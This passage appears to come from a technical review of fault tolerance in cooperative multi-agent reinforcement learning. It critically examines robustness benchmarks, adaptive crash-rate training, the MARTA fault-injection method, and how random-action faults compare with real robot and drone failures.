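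In another task, a team still reached its goal when the obstacles were larger and more numerous, although with minor collisions. In the resilience test, the aircraft started close to the goal, but one accelerated too fast and overshot it, and both then struggled to hold their positions. The team was therefore robust but not resilient, although the appendix swaps these labels, contradicting the definitions in the main text. Li and colleagues suggest that the policy responded as it would to a similar situation from training that needed a different response. Neither case involved random actions.

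A single sum also doesn't show how long recovery takes. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) instead compares a disturbed run with an undisturbed one over time and marks when the disruption begins, when performance is lowest and when recovery ends. In the quadrotor example, this comparison would show that team A recovers 20 steps after the fault and team B never does. The paper's definition of resilience is broader than the formula above because it covers both the drop in performance and the recovery.

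### Fault-free performance as a guide to robustness

Li and colleagues report correlations and averages over many disturbances, but they don't report returns under random actions separately for each environment or algorithm. A tester therefore can't learn from the study how much return a quadrotor team loses when one member acts at random in a fifth of its steps.

The study examines whether teams that perform well without faults also perform well with them. They usually did under mild disturbances, but the link weakened as disturbances became more severe. Li and colleagues found that the strength of this link correlated with the percentage of performance lost to each disturbance, at 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience.

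The pattern also held for random disturbances as a group, with a correlation of at least 0.6. This group appears to combine random actions with Gaussian noise in the observations. For all action disturbances together, the correlation for robustness was only 0.37, which could easily be due to chance. It rose to 0.69 without MADDPG, which held up unusually well when a single agent was disturbed.

Part of this result follows from the definition of robustness. As ε approaches zero, the return under the fault approaches the fault-free return, so the best team without faults must also be the best under a sufficiently mild fault. A team can also rank high under faults despite a large loss. If one team falls from 100 points to 80 and another from 70 to 65, the first is still ahead although it lost four times as much.

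A severe fault can change the ranking, as in the climbing game. The plans for the 11, 7 and 5 cells keep their fault-free order when the column agent acts at random with ε = 0.1 or 0.2, but the order reverses when the column agent always acts at random. A tester who tried only the study's two fault probabilities would miss the reversal.

Badly trained teams could make the correlation look stronger than it is among good teams. The 34 versions include some with learning rates ten times higher or lower than the default, and a team that has learned little will score badly in every test. An engineer choosing between two good teams would therefore want to know the correlation among good teams only.

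### Transfer between kinds and scopes of fault

Li and colleagues correlated results across all 13 disturbances to find out whether one test could replace another. Results for two action disturbances, or for two observation disturbances, agreed more closely than results for disturbances of different kinds. A team's score with random actions is therefore a better guide to how it copes with other wrong actions than to how it copes with a noisy sensor.

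Results also agreed less when one disturbance affected all agents and the other affected a single agent. Li and colleagues connect this with a weakness seen earlier in M3DDPG, whose agents trained against small disturbances to every agent but failed when one was severely disturbed. They cite their own EIR-MAPPO as an example of poor transfer between kinds of disturbance, because it prepares a team for faulty actions but leaves it vulnerable to errors in observations.

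The 2025 study describes disturbances of different kinds, and those of different scopes, as "uncorrelated". Its statistical tests support only the weaker claim that correlations are lower on average between kinds or scopes than within them. A lower correlation may still be useful to a tester.

The evidence for scope also seems weaker than it first appears, because the tests seem to count most pairs of disturbances twice. The degrees of freedom of the test for kinds imply 156 correlations, but 13 disturbances form only 78 pairs. The test for scopes implies 144, but only 12 disturbances have a scope, and these form 66 pairs. If the tests do count most pairs twice, correcting this would roughly halve the test statistics. The difference between kinds would still be statistically significant, but the difference between scopes would probably not be.

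In the larger teams, even a real difference between scopes could have two explanations. Faults in all agents spread the damage, but they also replace many more actions with random ones, as the earlier table shows. The robot-hand tasks avoid this problem because both tests replace 16 actions per episode. Separate results for these tasks would show whether scope matters when the number of random actions is the same.

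### MADDPG under action faults

Overall, the three algorithms were about equally robust. MADDPG did better when actions were disturbed, while MAPPO and HAPPO did better with disturbed observations. A designer who mainly expects broken controllers might start with MADDPG, and one who expects bad sensors with MAPPO or HAPPO. Li and colleagues recommend the same, but without the size of MADDPG's advantage under random actions, it is hard for a designer to judge how much performance to give up for it.

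The study credits the exploration noise that MADDPG keeps adding until training ends. MAPPO and HAPPO also start with quite random behaviour, but their policies become more predictable during training, so their agents see fewer mistakes by teammates late in training.

Noise is a plausible explanation for MADDPG's robustness, but the study's data provide little support for it. If noise made MADDPG robust, more noise should generally help, at least up to a point. Li and colleagues tried noise levels from 0.001 to 1 and found that the effect depended on the task. Too much noise can push a well-trained team into situations where it performs badly. Training with MADDPG's noise also differs from training with random faults, because the noise shifts the intended action slightly, while a fault replaces it completely.

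Li and colleagues attribute the better results of MAPPO and HAPPO under observation errors to the algorithms' centralised critics, which see information from the whole team during training. MADDPG also uses a centralised critic, so this can't explain the difference between the algorithms.

More exploration did help MAPPO and HAPPO. The entropy coefficient controls exploration by rewarding agents during training for varying their actions. In combination with other settings, the highest coefficient improved robustness but reduced fault-free performance.

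### Settings that changed robustness

In 9 of the 18 tasks, changing a single setting had a larger effect than changing the algorithm. Several common choices were harmful on average. With parameter sharing, all agents use the same neural network. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) blends predictions over shorter and longer periods to estimate how much better an action was than expected. PopArt rescales the returns that the critic predicts so that they stay in a steady range.

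Li and colleagues think parameter sharing keeps agents from learning the behaviors their roles require. They also suspect that a shared policy is easier to disrupt when teammates misbehave, because it relies on everyone acting the same way. They attribute GAE's problems to rare or widely varying rewards, which can make its predictions inaccurate.

Additional fault-free tests with MAPPO suggest that these effects depend heavily on the task. In a StarCraft battle with three soldiers, removing parameter sharing lowered the score from 18.6 to 11.6. When six agents controlled the joints of a simulated running body, removing parameter sharing raised the score from about 19,300 to 28,300, but removing GAE lowered it to 6,600.

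Changing one setting at a time also doesn't show how settings interact. Li and colleagues therefore estimated a weight for how much each setting contributed to the best combination for each task. A positive weight means the setting helped.

| Setting | On its own | Weight in combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter sharing on | Worse on average | 0.89 |
| GAE off | Better on average | −0.57 |
| PopArt off | Better on average | 2.05 |
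| Leaky ReLU, a network component that still passes a weak signal when its input is negative | Better on average | −0.24 |
| Faster learning for the critic | Better on average | 0.78 |

Turning off PopArt and speeding up the critic's learning helped alone and in combination. The evidence on the other three settings is mixed. Parameter sharing has a positive weight because it did well in the traffic tasks, where the agents have similar jobs. The study generally recommends using Leaky ReLU and turning off GAE, but both have negative weights, so a designer should test them on the task at hand first.

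These weights combine fault-free performance, robustness and resilience, and the last two cover all 13 disturbances, so none of the weights is specific to random actions. A setting could rank high because it helps with noisy sensors, even if it doesn't help a team with a member that acts randomly.

Another recommended setting is early stopping, which here means keeping the copy of the team with the best combined score for cooperation, robustness and resilience rather than the final copy. On average, this improved cooperation by 2.85 per cent, robustness by 13.62 per cent and resilience by 2.48 per cent. Some of the improvement may be luck, because the copy is chosen using the same kinds of score that the study reports. Early stopping also requires a tester to run disturbances during training, even though the agents don't learn from them. Since robustness transfers poorly between kinds of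 fault, a copy chosen for its overall score may not be the one that copes best with random actions.

With the best settings for each task, average cooperation improved by 52.60 per cent, robustness by 34.78 per cent and resilience by 60.34 per cent. These averages also cover all disturbances, and Li and colleagues give no separate figure for random actions.

The percentages are easy to misread. For comparisons between settings, Li and colleagues divide the change in return by what the default settings had gained over an untrained team:

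$$\frac{R_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{default}}}{R_{\text{default}} - R_{\text{untrained}}}$$

Suppose that, under some fault, an untrained team earns 20 points and a team with default settings earns 60. If the averages use this scale, an improvement of 34.78 per cent means 34.78 per cent of the 40-point gap, or 13.9 points, which raises the default team's return by 23 per cent. The scale can also produce very large percentages when the default team is barely better than an untrained one. This may be why a single setting changed robustness by as much as 1,123 per cent in one task. To limit the effect of such cases, Li and colleagues reduced the most extreme values before averaging.

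The researchers chose the best settings using the same performance results that they then reported, which tends to exaggerate the gain. In a more convincing test, they applied those settings to ERNIE, a method that trains teams to withstand disturbances, without retuning them. Cooperation improved by 89.43 per cent, robustness by 65.83 per cent and resilience by 82.96 per cent. The tasks were the same, though, so it is unclear how well the settings would work on a new one.

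### Low fault probabilities and simulated machines

The random-action tests are mild compared with a permanent failure. A run of consecutive random actions lasts 1.25 steps on average at ε = 0.2 and 1.11 at ε = 0.1. The team therefore almost always gets a chance to correct a mistake straight away, and the healthy agents never have to manage without their faulty teammate for long.

How mild this is depends on the length of a step. The study varies the duration of a quadrotor episode between 10 and 20 seconds. An episode has about 1,600 steps, so one random command lasts roughly a hundredth of a second, and the aircraft can hardly move in that time. A controller that failed for half a second would send about 50 random commands in a row, as in the example of teams A and B. Such a run would practically never occur at ε = 0.2.

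The study did not test agents that act at random for a whole episode. Its results are therefore most relevant to brief, scattered errors, such as an occasional corrupted command, and provide little evidence about a robot whose controller has failed permanently. Extrapolating from one to the other would be risky, since the study found that fault-free performance becomes a poorer guide as disturbances grow more severe.

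Li and colleagues ran all the tests in simulation, although they call the four environments "real-world". They mean that policies from the robot simulators can run on physical machines, and that the traffic and power-grid environments draw on real data. But they left out the traffic task based on the streets of Monaco because its agents have different observations and actions, and the remaining signal-control task uses an artificial street grid. A simulator can also restart a quadrotor from any disturbed position, but a real quadrotor may be unable to fly after hitting an obstacle.

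## Training with injected faults

The teams in the 2025 study encountered faults only after training. A designer who expects failures can instead train a team with failing members, which requires a way to decide when they fail. The simplest is a fixed failure rate. In 2022, Zhao and colleagues used a program that adjusted the rate as the team improved. In 2026, Mguni and colleagues trained a program to choose when each fault occurs and which agent it affects.

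### A coach that adjusts the crash rate

Zhao and colleagues crash each agent independently for a whole episode with probability $\alpha$, the crash rate. A crashed agent stands still in the grid world and acts at random in StarCraft II.

A fixed crash rate can make training too easy or too hard. With eight agents and a rate of 0.01, 92 per cent of training episodes contain no crash, so the team gets little practice at handling one. Raising the rate to 0.1 puts at least one crash in 57 per cent of episodes and two or more in 19 per cent. A team that can't yet win when no agent has crashed may learn little from these episodes.

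Zhao and colleagues call the program that sets the rate a coach, and they compared three kinds. One keeps the rate at 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10 throughout. Another follows a curriculum, raising the rate steadily from 0 to 0.1 whether or not the team keeps up. The adaptive coach looks at the team's results and sets the next rate to

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \rho\,(w_t - \alpha_t)$$

where $w_t$ is 1 if the team's performance reached a threshold $\beta$ and 0 if it did not, and $\rho$ is the step size. Starting from zero, 36 successes in a row bring the rate to 0.1 when $\rho$ is 0.003. At 0.015 it takes 7 successes, and at 0.001 it takes 106.

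Under this rule, with a rate of 0.1 and $\rho = 0.003$, a success raises the rate by 0.0027 and a failure lowers it by only 0.0003. On average, the rate stops rising when it equals the share of successes. At 0.1, the team therefore has to miss its threshold nine times out of ten before the coach stops making the task harder.

To avoid hopeless episodes, the adaptive coach also redraws the crashes whenever more than $n\alpha$ of the $n$ agents have crashed, where $\alpha$ is the crash rate. If this limit is taken literally, a team of three could have no crashes until the rate reached one third. Either Zhao and colleagues rounded the limit up, or the rate climbed well above 0.1 during training. If the rate climbed, the adaptive teams practised with more crashes than the curriculum teams, whose rate stopped at 0.1.

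Training with the adaptive coach solved the button game. When its partner stood still, the healthy agent now touched its own button and then the second one, whereas before it had wandered about after touching its own.

### Better fault tolerance or better play

The StarCraft results cover four battles, one with three agents and the others with eight each. The table shows the win percentage averaged over the four.

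| Training | Test at crash rate 0.01 | Test at 0.05 | Test at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crashes | 83.8 | 71.2 | 60.2 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 86.5 | 73.9 | 61.4 |
| Fixed at 0.05 | 87.8 | 77.0 | 63.7 |
| Fixed at 0.10 | 87.4 | 77.4 | 67.7 |
| Curriculum | 89.6 | 77.4 | 65.4 |
| Adaptive, without redrawing | 87.9 | 77.0 | 66.4 |
| Adaptive | 91.2 | 81.1 | 70.8 |

The adaptive coach had the highest average at every test rate, and its lead over crash-free training grew from 7 points to 11 as crashes became more common. At a test rate of 0.10, the lead ranged from 3 points in one of the eight-agent battles to 22 in the three-agent battle.

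Much of this lead comes from battles without a crash. In the three-agent battle at a test crash rate of 0.01, the adaptive teams won 88.6 per cent of battles and the teams trained without crashes won 67.0 per cent. Only 3 per cent of those battles contain a crash, so crashes can explain at most 3 points of the 21.6-point gap. The adaptive teams must have been much better at the game itself. When the crash rate rose to 0.10, both teams' win rates fell by about the same amount, 9.4 points with the coach and 10.1 without.

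Across all four battles, the drop between these two test rates averaged 20.4 points with the coach and 23.6 without it. The clearest gain in fault tolerance was in a battle of eight marines against five enemies, where the coach reduced the drop from 22.5 points to 13.1.

Training with crashes may improve normal play because crashes make a simple winning strategy fail. In one battle, ordinary QMIX teams learned only to attack continuously, which was enough to win when all eight soldiers worked. The adaptive teams split up. Some soldiers lured away the enemies that can attack only at close range, stepping back after each shot, while the rest concentrated their fire on the remaining enemies.

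Part of the coach's lead in the three-agent battle may also be due to bad luck in a few baseline runs. A fixed crash rate of 0.01 raised the win rate there by 18 points over crash-free training, although only 3 per cent of the training episodes differed. Win rates varied a lot between the five seeds, with a standard deviation of 15.5 points for crash-free training.

Zhao and colleagues also tuned the adaptive coach more, searching over four thresholds and four step sizes and using the best combination. They give results for seven combinations in the three-agent battle. At a test rate of 0.10, all seven beat crash-free training, but only two beat training at a fixed rate of 0.10. A designer without time for this search might do about as well with a fixed rate.

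In these battles, at least, training at a fixed crash rate that was too high was safer than training at one that was too low. Teams that had trained at 0.01 won 6 points less at a test rate of 0.10 than teams that had trained at 0.10. At a test rate of 0.01, the teams that had trained at 0.10 did slightly better on average than those that had trained at 0.01.

### A program that chooses the moment

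A crash rate applies equally to all agents at all moments. But a robot that turns the wrong way in an empty aisle causes little disruption, while the same mistake at a crossing can hold up everyone. Mguni and colleagues presented a method called MARTA (Multi-Agent Robust Training Algorithm) at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. It looks for the moments when a mistake would be especially disruptive.

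MARTA adds two learning programs, the Switcher and the Adversary, to the training of a team. At each step, the Switcher picks one agent or none. If it picks an agent, the Adversary replaces that agent's action, and the others act as usual. The replacement can be uniformly random or worst-case. Meanwhile, the team learns to maximize its reward despite these faults.

According to *Fault Tolerant Multi-agent Learning With Adversarial Budget Constraints*, an earlier version of the paper, the agents and the Adversary learn with QMIX. The Switcher uses soft actor-critic, a method that rewards varied choices. With $N$ agents, the Switcher has only $N+1$ options at each step, so it can learn relatively quickly.

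The Switcher gains when the team loses, but it pays a cost $c$ for every fault. It maximises

$$v_S = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\,(r_t + c\,I_t)\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the team reward and $I_t$ is 1 if the Switcher causes a fault at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. A fault is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the team's expected return by more than $c$.

The next table gives the largest expected loss that a fault in one agent can cause under two of the team's plans in the climbing game.

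| Team's plan | Loss with a random action | Loss with a worst-case action |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cell | 17.3 | 41 |
| 5 cell | 3.3 | 5 |

At $c = 10$, the Switcher attacks the plan for the 11 cell in every round but never the plan for the 5 cell, so the team does better with the 5 cell. At $c = 30$, the Switcher still attacks the plan for the 11 cell if the Adversary uses worst-case actions, but not if it uses random ones. When $c$ is above 41, the Switcher never attacks, and the team can safely aim for the 11 cell.

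The same cost $c$ is therefore stricter when faults are random, so a designer who changes the Adversary may also have to change $c$. Because $c$ is measured in units of reward, a value that suits one task may be useless in another.

As $c$ approaches zero, the Switcher gains from any fault that does even slight harm, so faults become almost constant. Mguni and colleagues consider constant attack the wrong model for most machines because real failures are often sparse. They also expect it to make teams too cautious, as happened to the factory teams that trained with saboteurs present for whole episodes.

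Yet the earlier version of the paper lists $c = 0$ as the default in its experiments, so the Switcher is not penalized for triggering faults. It can still be selective to some degree, since it can disable only one agent at a time and gains nothing from a harmless fault. But if most of the reported gains come from runs with $c = 0$, they are weak evidence that the cost helps.

Mguni and colleagues varied $c$ in Traffic Junction, a game in which agents must cross intersections without colliding. Higher values of $c$ led to fewer faults, as intended. A map of the Switcher's choices in the same game shows most faults at the intersections, entries and exits, where one blocked agent can hold up many others.

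### A limited number of faults

When it is hard to choose a cost, the designer can set a budget instead. In this variant, MARTA-B, the Switcher may cause at most $n$ faults. The number that remains,

$$y_t = n - \sum_{k \le t} I_k$$

becomes part of the state that the Switcher sees. With many faults left it can afford to spend one on a quiet stretch of road, and with one left it does better to wait for a busy junction. A budget is easier to interpret than a cost because it counts faults rather than points of reward. The formal constraint adds up the faults of all training episodes, though, so a designer who thinks in faults per episode has to multiply by the number of episodes.

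Individual faults can be short, because neither the cost nor the budget makes them last. In one version of the algorithm, the listed probabilities that a fault ends at each step are between 0.5 and 0.95, so the average fault lasts between one and two steps. A team trained this way practises recovering from many short errors but seldom has to manage for long without any one member.

### What the convergence theorems cover

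Training several programs against each other can cycle without converging. The agents adapt to the Switcher's latest strategy, the Switcher finds a new one, and the agents have to adapt again. Mguni and colleagues prove that MARTA avoids this under certain conditions.

The proof concerns the rule $T$ that updates the estimated values $Q$ of the possible actions. For any two sets of estimates,

$$\lVert TQ - TQ' \rVert_\infty \le \gamma\,\lVert Q - Q' \rVert_\infty$$

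where the norm is the largest difference between them. Each full update therefore shrinks the distance to the solution by at least the factor $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, 459 updates reduce an error to less than 1 per cent of its original size. There can be only one solution, because two different ones would have to move closer together without moving. At the solution, no agent can raise the team's reward by changing its own policy.

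The result holds in the tabular case, where the program stores a separate value for every combination of state and actions. The rewards must have finite variance, the environment's statistics must not change over time, and the Switcher may cause only a finite number of faults. The result also covers a uniformly random Adversary, which is a special case of an Adversary that chooses its actions by chance. Similar theorems hold for the variant with a budget.

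Mguni and colleagues extend the result to linear approximation, where the value is a weighted sum of fixed features of the state. Training still converges, but the solution's error can be up to $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$ times that of the best possible weighted sum, or about 7 times at $\gamma = 0.99$.

The theorems do not extend to deep neural networks, which the agents, the Adversary and the Switcher all used in the experiments. The update rule in the proof also uses the full state to choose the actions of all healthy agents together, whereas in use each agent acts on its own observations. The proofs are a reason to think the method has a sensible target, but they don't guarantee that a trained team reaches it.

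### Gains in four environments

Mguni and colleagues tested MARTA in Traffic Junction, Level-Based Foraging, the pursuit game SimpleTag and StarCraft II. They added it to existing algorithms, including QMIX, MADDPG and VDN (value decomposition networks, which add up the agents' value estimates). At each step of a test, one agent malfunctioned with probability $p$. The faulty agent was either the same one throughout or drawn at random each time.

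The next table gives the final returns in three of the environments, with the standard deviation across three seeds.

| Task and algorithm | Faulty agent and $p$ | Without MARTA | With MARTA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Junction, QMIX | Fixed, 0.1 | −54.2 ± 1.1 | −48.2 ± 4.7 | 11.1% |
| Traffic Junction, VDN | Changing, 0.1 | −40.1 ± 2.2 | −24.9 ± 0.8 | 37.8% |
| Foraging, QMIX | Changing, 0.2 | 0.65 ± 0.28 | 0.94 ± 0.04 | 44.6% |
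| Foraging, VDN | Changing, 0.4 | 0.94 ± 0.002 | 0.97 ± 0.02 | 3.2% |
| Pursuit, QMIX | Fixed, 0.1 | 395 ± 15 | 480 ± 26 | 21.4% |
| Pursuit, MADDPG | Changing, 0.4 | 267 ± 9 | 298 ± 6 | 11.2% |

MARTA improved the average return in all six comparisons. In a StarCraft battle with three marines per side, Mguni and colleagues report gains above 100 per cent with both QMIX and VDN.

With only three seeds, however, some of the gains could be due to chance. A t-test on the figures in the table, allowing for unequal variances, suggests that the gain with VDN in Traffic Junction and both gains in pursuit are probably real. The other three gains, including the largest in the table, aren't significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

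The 44.6 per cent gain from adding MARTA to QMIX in foraging may come from a single bad run. Two runs scoring 0.81 and one scoring 0.33 would give the mean reported for QMIX without MARTA, and nearly the same standard deviation. VDN without MARTA scored 0.94 in the same game with faults twice as frequent, so a good score is possible despite the faults. MARTA may have kept QMIX from failing to learn in one run, which is useful but different from making a competent team fault-tolerant.

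The percentages are also hard to interpret because the zero point of the reward is arbitrary. In Traffic Junction, 11.1 per cent is 6 points out of 54.2. A gain above 100 per cent only means that the baseline earned less than half as much, which can happen because MARTA did well or because the baseline did badly.

The main text of the earlier version describes reporting only the best copy of each team, which would make the results look better than they are. But the appendix describes the table's figures as averages of the last five evaluations. If the appendix is right, picking the best copy affects the learning curves but not these percentages.

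The area under the learning curve, which measures a team's performance over the whole of training, was higher with MARTA in five of the six comparisons, by between 2.4 and 38.8 per cent. In Traffic Junction with QMIX, it was 42.1 per cent worse, so the team must have lagged behind the baseline for much of training before overtaking it. The earlier version nevertheless claims a consistently higher area.

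### Learned timing against random timing

The teams without MARTA also trained with faults, which occurred at random times without a Switcher. This is a harder comparison than in the StarCraft tests of Zhao and colleagues, where the baseline trained without crashes. A gain over these teams means that MARTA did better than ordinary training with random faults.

MARTA and the baselines differed in their fault actions as well as their timing. According to *Fault Tolerant Multi-agent Learning With Adversarial Budget Constraints*, the baselines used uniformly random fault actions and MARTA used worst-case ones. The gain could therefore come from better timing, more damaging actions or both. Mguni and colleagues also compare learned and random timing directly, but only in a plot without numbers, so the share of each gain due to timing is unknown.

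There is still a good argument for learned timing. Suppose an agent spends two of an episode's 40 steps at a busy junction. If it fails at random in a tenth of its steps, it fails at the junction only about once in five episodes. A Switcher could make it fail there in every episode, so the team would get about five times as much practice with that failure.

In Traffic Junction, Mguni and colleagues also increased the fault probability $p$. The return of ordinary QMIX fell quickly as faults became more frequent, while that of the MARTA team did not fall. The MARTA team may have coped with the additional faults, or it may have driven so cautiously from the start that they made little difference. Testing the same teams without faults would help distinguish these explanations.

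### Random and worst-case faults in the results

MARTA's returns under random actions would indicate how it copes with broken controllers, but none of the paper's tables separates them from its returns under worst-case actions.

The faults in the main tests are described as matching those in training, which is also ambiguous. Taken literally, this means the baselines faced random actions and the MARTA teams faced worst-case ones, so MARTA won despite a harder test. If all teams instead faced the same faults, either the baselines or the MARTA teams met a kind they had not trained with, and how to interpret MARTA's win depends heavily on which.

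The two kinds may not even differ much in every game. In the tests, the worst-case fault is a random draw in which actions with lower estimated values are more likely:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{-Q(a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{-Q(b)}}$$

The size of the effect depends on the scale of the rewards. Scores in foraging range from roughly 0 to 1. If an agent has six actions, one with a value of 0 and five with a value of 1, the formula makes it pick the worst action 35 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for a uniform draw. In the pursuit game, where returns are in the hundreds, the same formula could make it pick the worst action almost every time. A "worst-case" fault in foraging is therefore closer to a biased random fault than to deliberate sabotage.

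### When training faults don't match real ones

Mguni and colleagues also tested teams on faults that differed from those in training, either in which agents failed or in how the faulty agent acted. They compared these teams with teams trained and tested on the same faults, using several values of $c$ in Traffic Junction. The difference was large enough for them to call generalisation difficult, but they show it only in a plot, without numerical values.

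Learning when to inject faults deliberately makes training differ from use, because real faults aren't timed to do the most damage. Suppose that the column agent in the climbing game acts at random in a tenth of the rounds in use. The plan for the 11 cell then earns 9.3 points per round on average, and the plan for the 5 cell earns 4.7. If the Switcher makes the agent act at random in half of the training rounds, the plan for the 5 cell earns more in training, 3.3 points against 2.3. A team that learns that plan gives up 4.6 points per round in use. The StarCraft teams that trained with too many crashes suffered no such loss, so the danger depends on whether caution greatly lowers the score in the task.

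MARTA is also weaker in small teams. In foraging with QMIX and $p = 0.2$, it did worse than the baseline with two agents but better with more. The earlier version of the paper attributes this to a lack of redundancy, since one failure removes half of a two-agent team, but the baseline lost half its team too. A more likely reason is that a healthy agent can't collect food that requires two agents, so it learns little from practice with a disabled partner and has less time to learn to cooperate.

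The comparison with EIR-MAPPO, whose agents estimate which teammate is faulty, is hard to judge for a similar reason. Mguni and colleagues claim a consistent improvement over existing methods, but they present this comparison only as curves. EIR-MAPPO assumes that the same agent stays faulty for a whole episode, while MARTA can switch the fault to a different agent at any step. Errors that last only a step or two give agents little evidence of which teammate is faulty, so tests with such faults would favour MARTA. If one agent were permanently broken, EIR-MAPPO might well perform better because its agents could work out which one it was.

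MARTA is simpler to use after training than EIR-MAPPO, which has to keep its belief network running. MARTA no longer needs the Switcher or the Adversary, and its agents run at the same speed as an ordinary team.

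## How random actions compare with real faults

In most of these tests, a fault lasts either one or two steps or a whole episode, and the faulty agent acts at random or tries to do damage. Records from real machines show how long faults last in practice and how machines behave during them.

### Faults in robots and drones

*Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004) classified 44 failures of ground robots from 13 studies of search and rescue and military use. The robots averaged 6 to 20 hours between failures, depending on what counted as a failure. The most common physical sources were the control system and the effectors, the parts a robot uses to move around or handle objects. In one of the studies, 94 per cent of failures suspended the robot's task until someone repaired it, so failures usually stopped the robot rather than making it act erratically.

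*Exploring Civil Drone Accidents and Incidents to Help Prevent Potential Air Disasters* (Wild, Murray and Baxter, 2016) covers 152 drone events from 2006 to 2015. Equipment problems contributed more often than human error, the reverse of the pattern in commercial aviation. Digital Trends, reporting on the study, put technical causes at about 64 per cent and named lost communication with the operator as the most common. These figures are rough because operators did not have to report such events. Depending on its programming, a drone that loses contact may hover, land, fly home or continue with its last command, and none of these is a random action.

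*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) has the most detailed recent figures. In that study, 96 robots practised manipulation tasks for a working day, and 22 of them had a total of 30 faults.

| Cause | Faults | Share | Median duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer or network | 19 | 63% | 15 minutes |
| Chassis, joints, battery or sensors | 9 | 30% | 8 minutes (longest 72) |
| Robot not ready, for example switched off | 2 | 7% | Not given |

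The faults took up 1.3 per cent of the robots' total time. Setting ε to 0.013 in the fault formula would replace the same share of actions with random ones, but each run of random actions would last only slightly more than one step on average. The robots took about 3,500 steps in a typical four-minute packaging episode, so a 15-minute fault lasted well over 10,000 steps.

The faults weren't independent either. When a host computer ran out of memory, four robots stopped within two minutes of each other. If each robot were independently down 1.3 per cent of the time, a particular group of four would be down together for only about 3 seconds in every 100 million. The 96 robots shared a policy but did not depend on each other to finish a task, so these figures show how long faults last and how they cluster, but not how a broken robot affects its teammates.

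*Failing Gracefully* (Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) lists 19 kinds of failure for testing household robots in simulation, including locked joints, weak grips, drifting sensors, late commands and power loss. Eleven of the 19 develop gradually. The list includes random noise as a sensor fault but does not include random commands. It reflects what roboticists consider worth simulating and does not measure how often each failure occurs.

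Gradual faults also give a team time to act. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) proposes repairing robots in a swarm before a developing fault hinders the others. In almost all tests, this worked at least as well as waiting for the fault to have an effect. A random-action test that switches an agent from normal to fully random actions in one step cannot show whether a team would benefit from early warning.

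### A robot that cannot move but still signals

A robot that has partly failed can hinder its teammates more than one that has failed completely. In *Safety in numbers*, Winfield and Nembrini used a safety engineering method that traces the effects of each possible failure to question the common claim that robot swarms are naturally robust. Bjerknes and Winfield later tested the claim in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* by deliberately making real robots fail.

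Ten small wheeled robots had to move together to an infrared beacon. Each robot could detect whether the beacon's light reached it, but not where the light came from. The robots also flashed infrared signals, which each robot used to estimate where the swarm's centre was. A robot turned towards this estimated centre when it had not needed to avoid a neighbour for 2.5 seconds. Robots in the beacon's light kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots shaded by others. This difference made the whole swarm drift towards the beacon at about 12 centimetres a minute, as long as at least five robots were working.

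Bjerknes and Winfield compared two failures. In the first, a robot lost all power and became an obstacle. In the second, it lost only its motors and kept flashing, so the others still treated it as part of the swarm. They ran each case ten times and measured the time from the failure until the last departing robot escaped the failed robot's influence.

| Failed robots | Mean time | Standard deviation | Delay over baseline |
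|---|---|---|---|
| None that slow the swarm (baseline) | 328 s | 174 s | – |
| One, completely dead | 387 s | 132 s | 59 s |
| Two, completely dead | 453 s | 172 s | 125 s |
| One, only motors dead | 879 s | 417 s | 551 s |
| Two, only motors dead | 1,279 s | Not given | 951 s |

A single robot with dead motors delayed the swarm about nine times as long as a completely dead one. The exact ratio is uncertain because the completely dead robot's delay of 59 seconds is smaller than its standard error of 69 seconds. The difference between the two delays is much clearer, at 492 seconds or 3.6 standard errors. When two robots had dead motors, the swarm reached the beacon in only six of ten runs, and up to three healthy robots stayed behind in those six. The mean of 1,279 seconds therefore probably understates the harm.

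Interference causes nearly all of this additional delay. Both kinds of failed robot stop contributing, but only the kind that still signals attracts its teammates.

Adding robots does not solve the problem, because a larger swarm moves more slowly and has further to go before all of it has passed the failed robot. Bjerknes and Winfield estimate that a swarm of $N$ robots needs about $87.9N$ seconds to get past, which is 59 minutes for 40 robots. If each robot runs for an average of eight hours between failures, 4.6 of the 40 fail during those 59 minutes. They assume that a swarm tolerates failures in a tenth of its members, or four here, so its reliability is about 0.5. If the average is 24 hours instead, the largest swarm with a reliability of 0.9 grows from 20 robots to 70.

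These sizes are rough because the model extrapolates from ten robots and assumes every failure is of the more harmful kind. But the argument behind them is sound for any swarm in which robots fail faster than the healthy ones can get away from the failed ones.

Bjerknes and Winfield didn't test a robot with random wheel commands, but it would probably act more like the one with dead motors than the completely dead one, because it would stay in roughly the same area and keep flashing. If the tester also randomises its signals, however, the robot may attract its teammates much less. A random-action test can therefore reveal or miss this kind of failure, depending on which of the robot's outputs the tester randomises.

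### Random moves cancel and stuck moves add up

The clearest difference between a random agent and a stuck one is how far each travels. Suppose an agent on an open grid moves one cell north, south, east or west or stays where it is, each with probability 1/5. Let $x_t$ be its move at step $t$. After $T$ steps, its mean squared distance from the start is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x_1 + \dots + x_T\rVert^2 = \sum_{t}\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x_t\rVert^2 + \sum_{s\neq t}\mathbb{E}\,[x_s\cdot x_t] = 0.8\,T$$

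The first sum is $0.8\,T$ because the agent moves in four steps out of five. The second is zero because the moves are independent and opposite directions are equally likely. After 50 steps, the root-mean-square distance is $\sqrt{40}$, or about 6.3 cells, while an agent stuck on "north" is 50 cells away. After 200 steps, the distances are about 12.6 and 200 cells.

A fault can also fall between these two extremes. If the simulator draws a random action and holds it for $L$ steps before drawing the next, the root mean square distance becomes $\sqrt{0.8\,L\,T}$.

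| Steps for which each random action lasts | Distance after 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 cells |
| 5 | 14.1 cells |
| 10 | 20 cells |
| 50 | 44.7 cells |

The last distance is below 50 because one agent in five gets stuck on "stay" and never moves.

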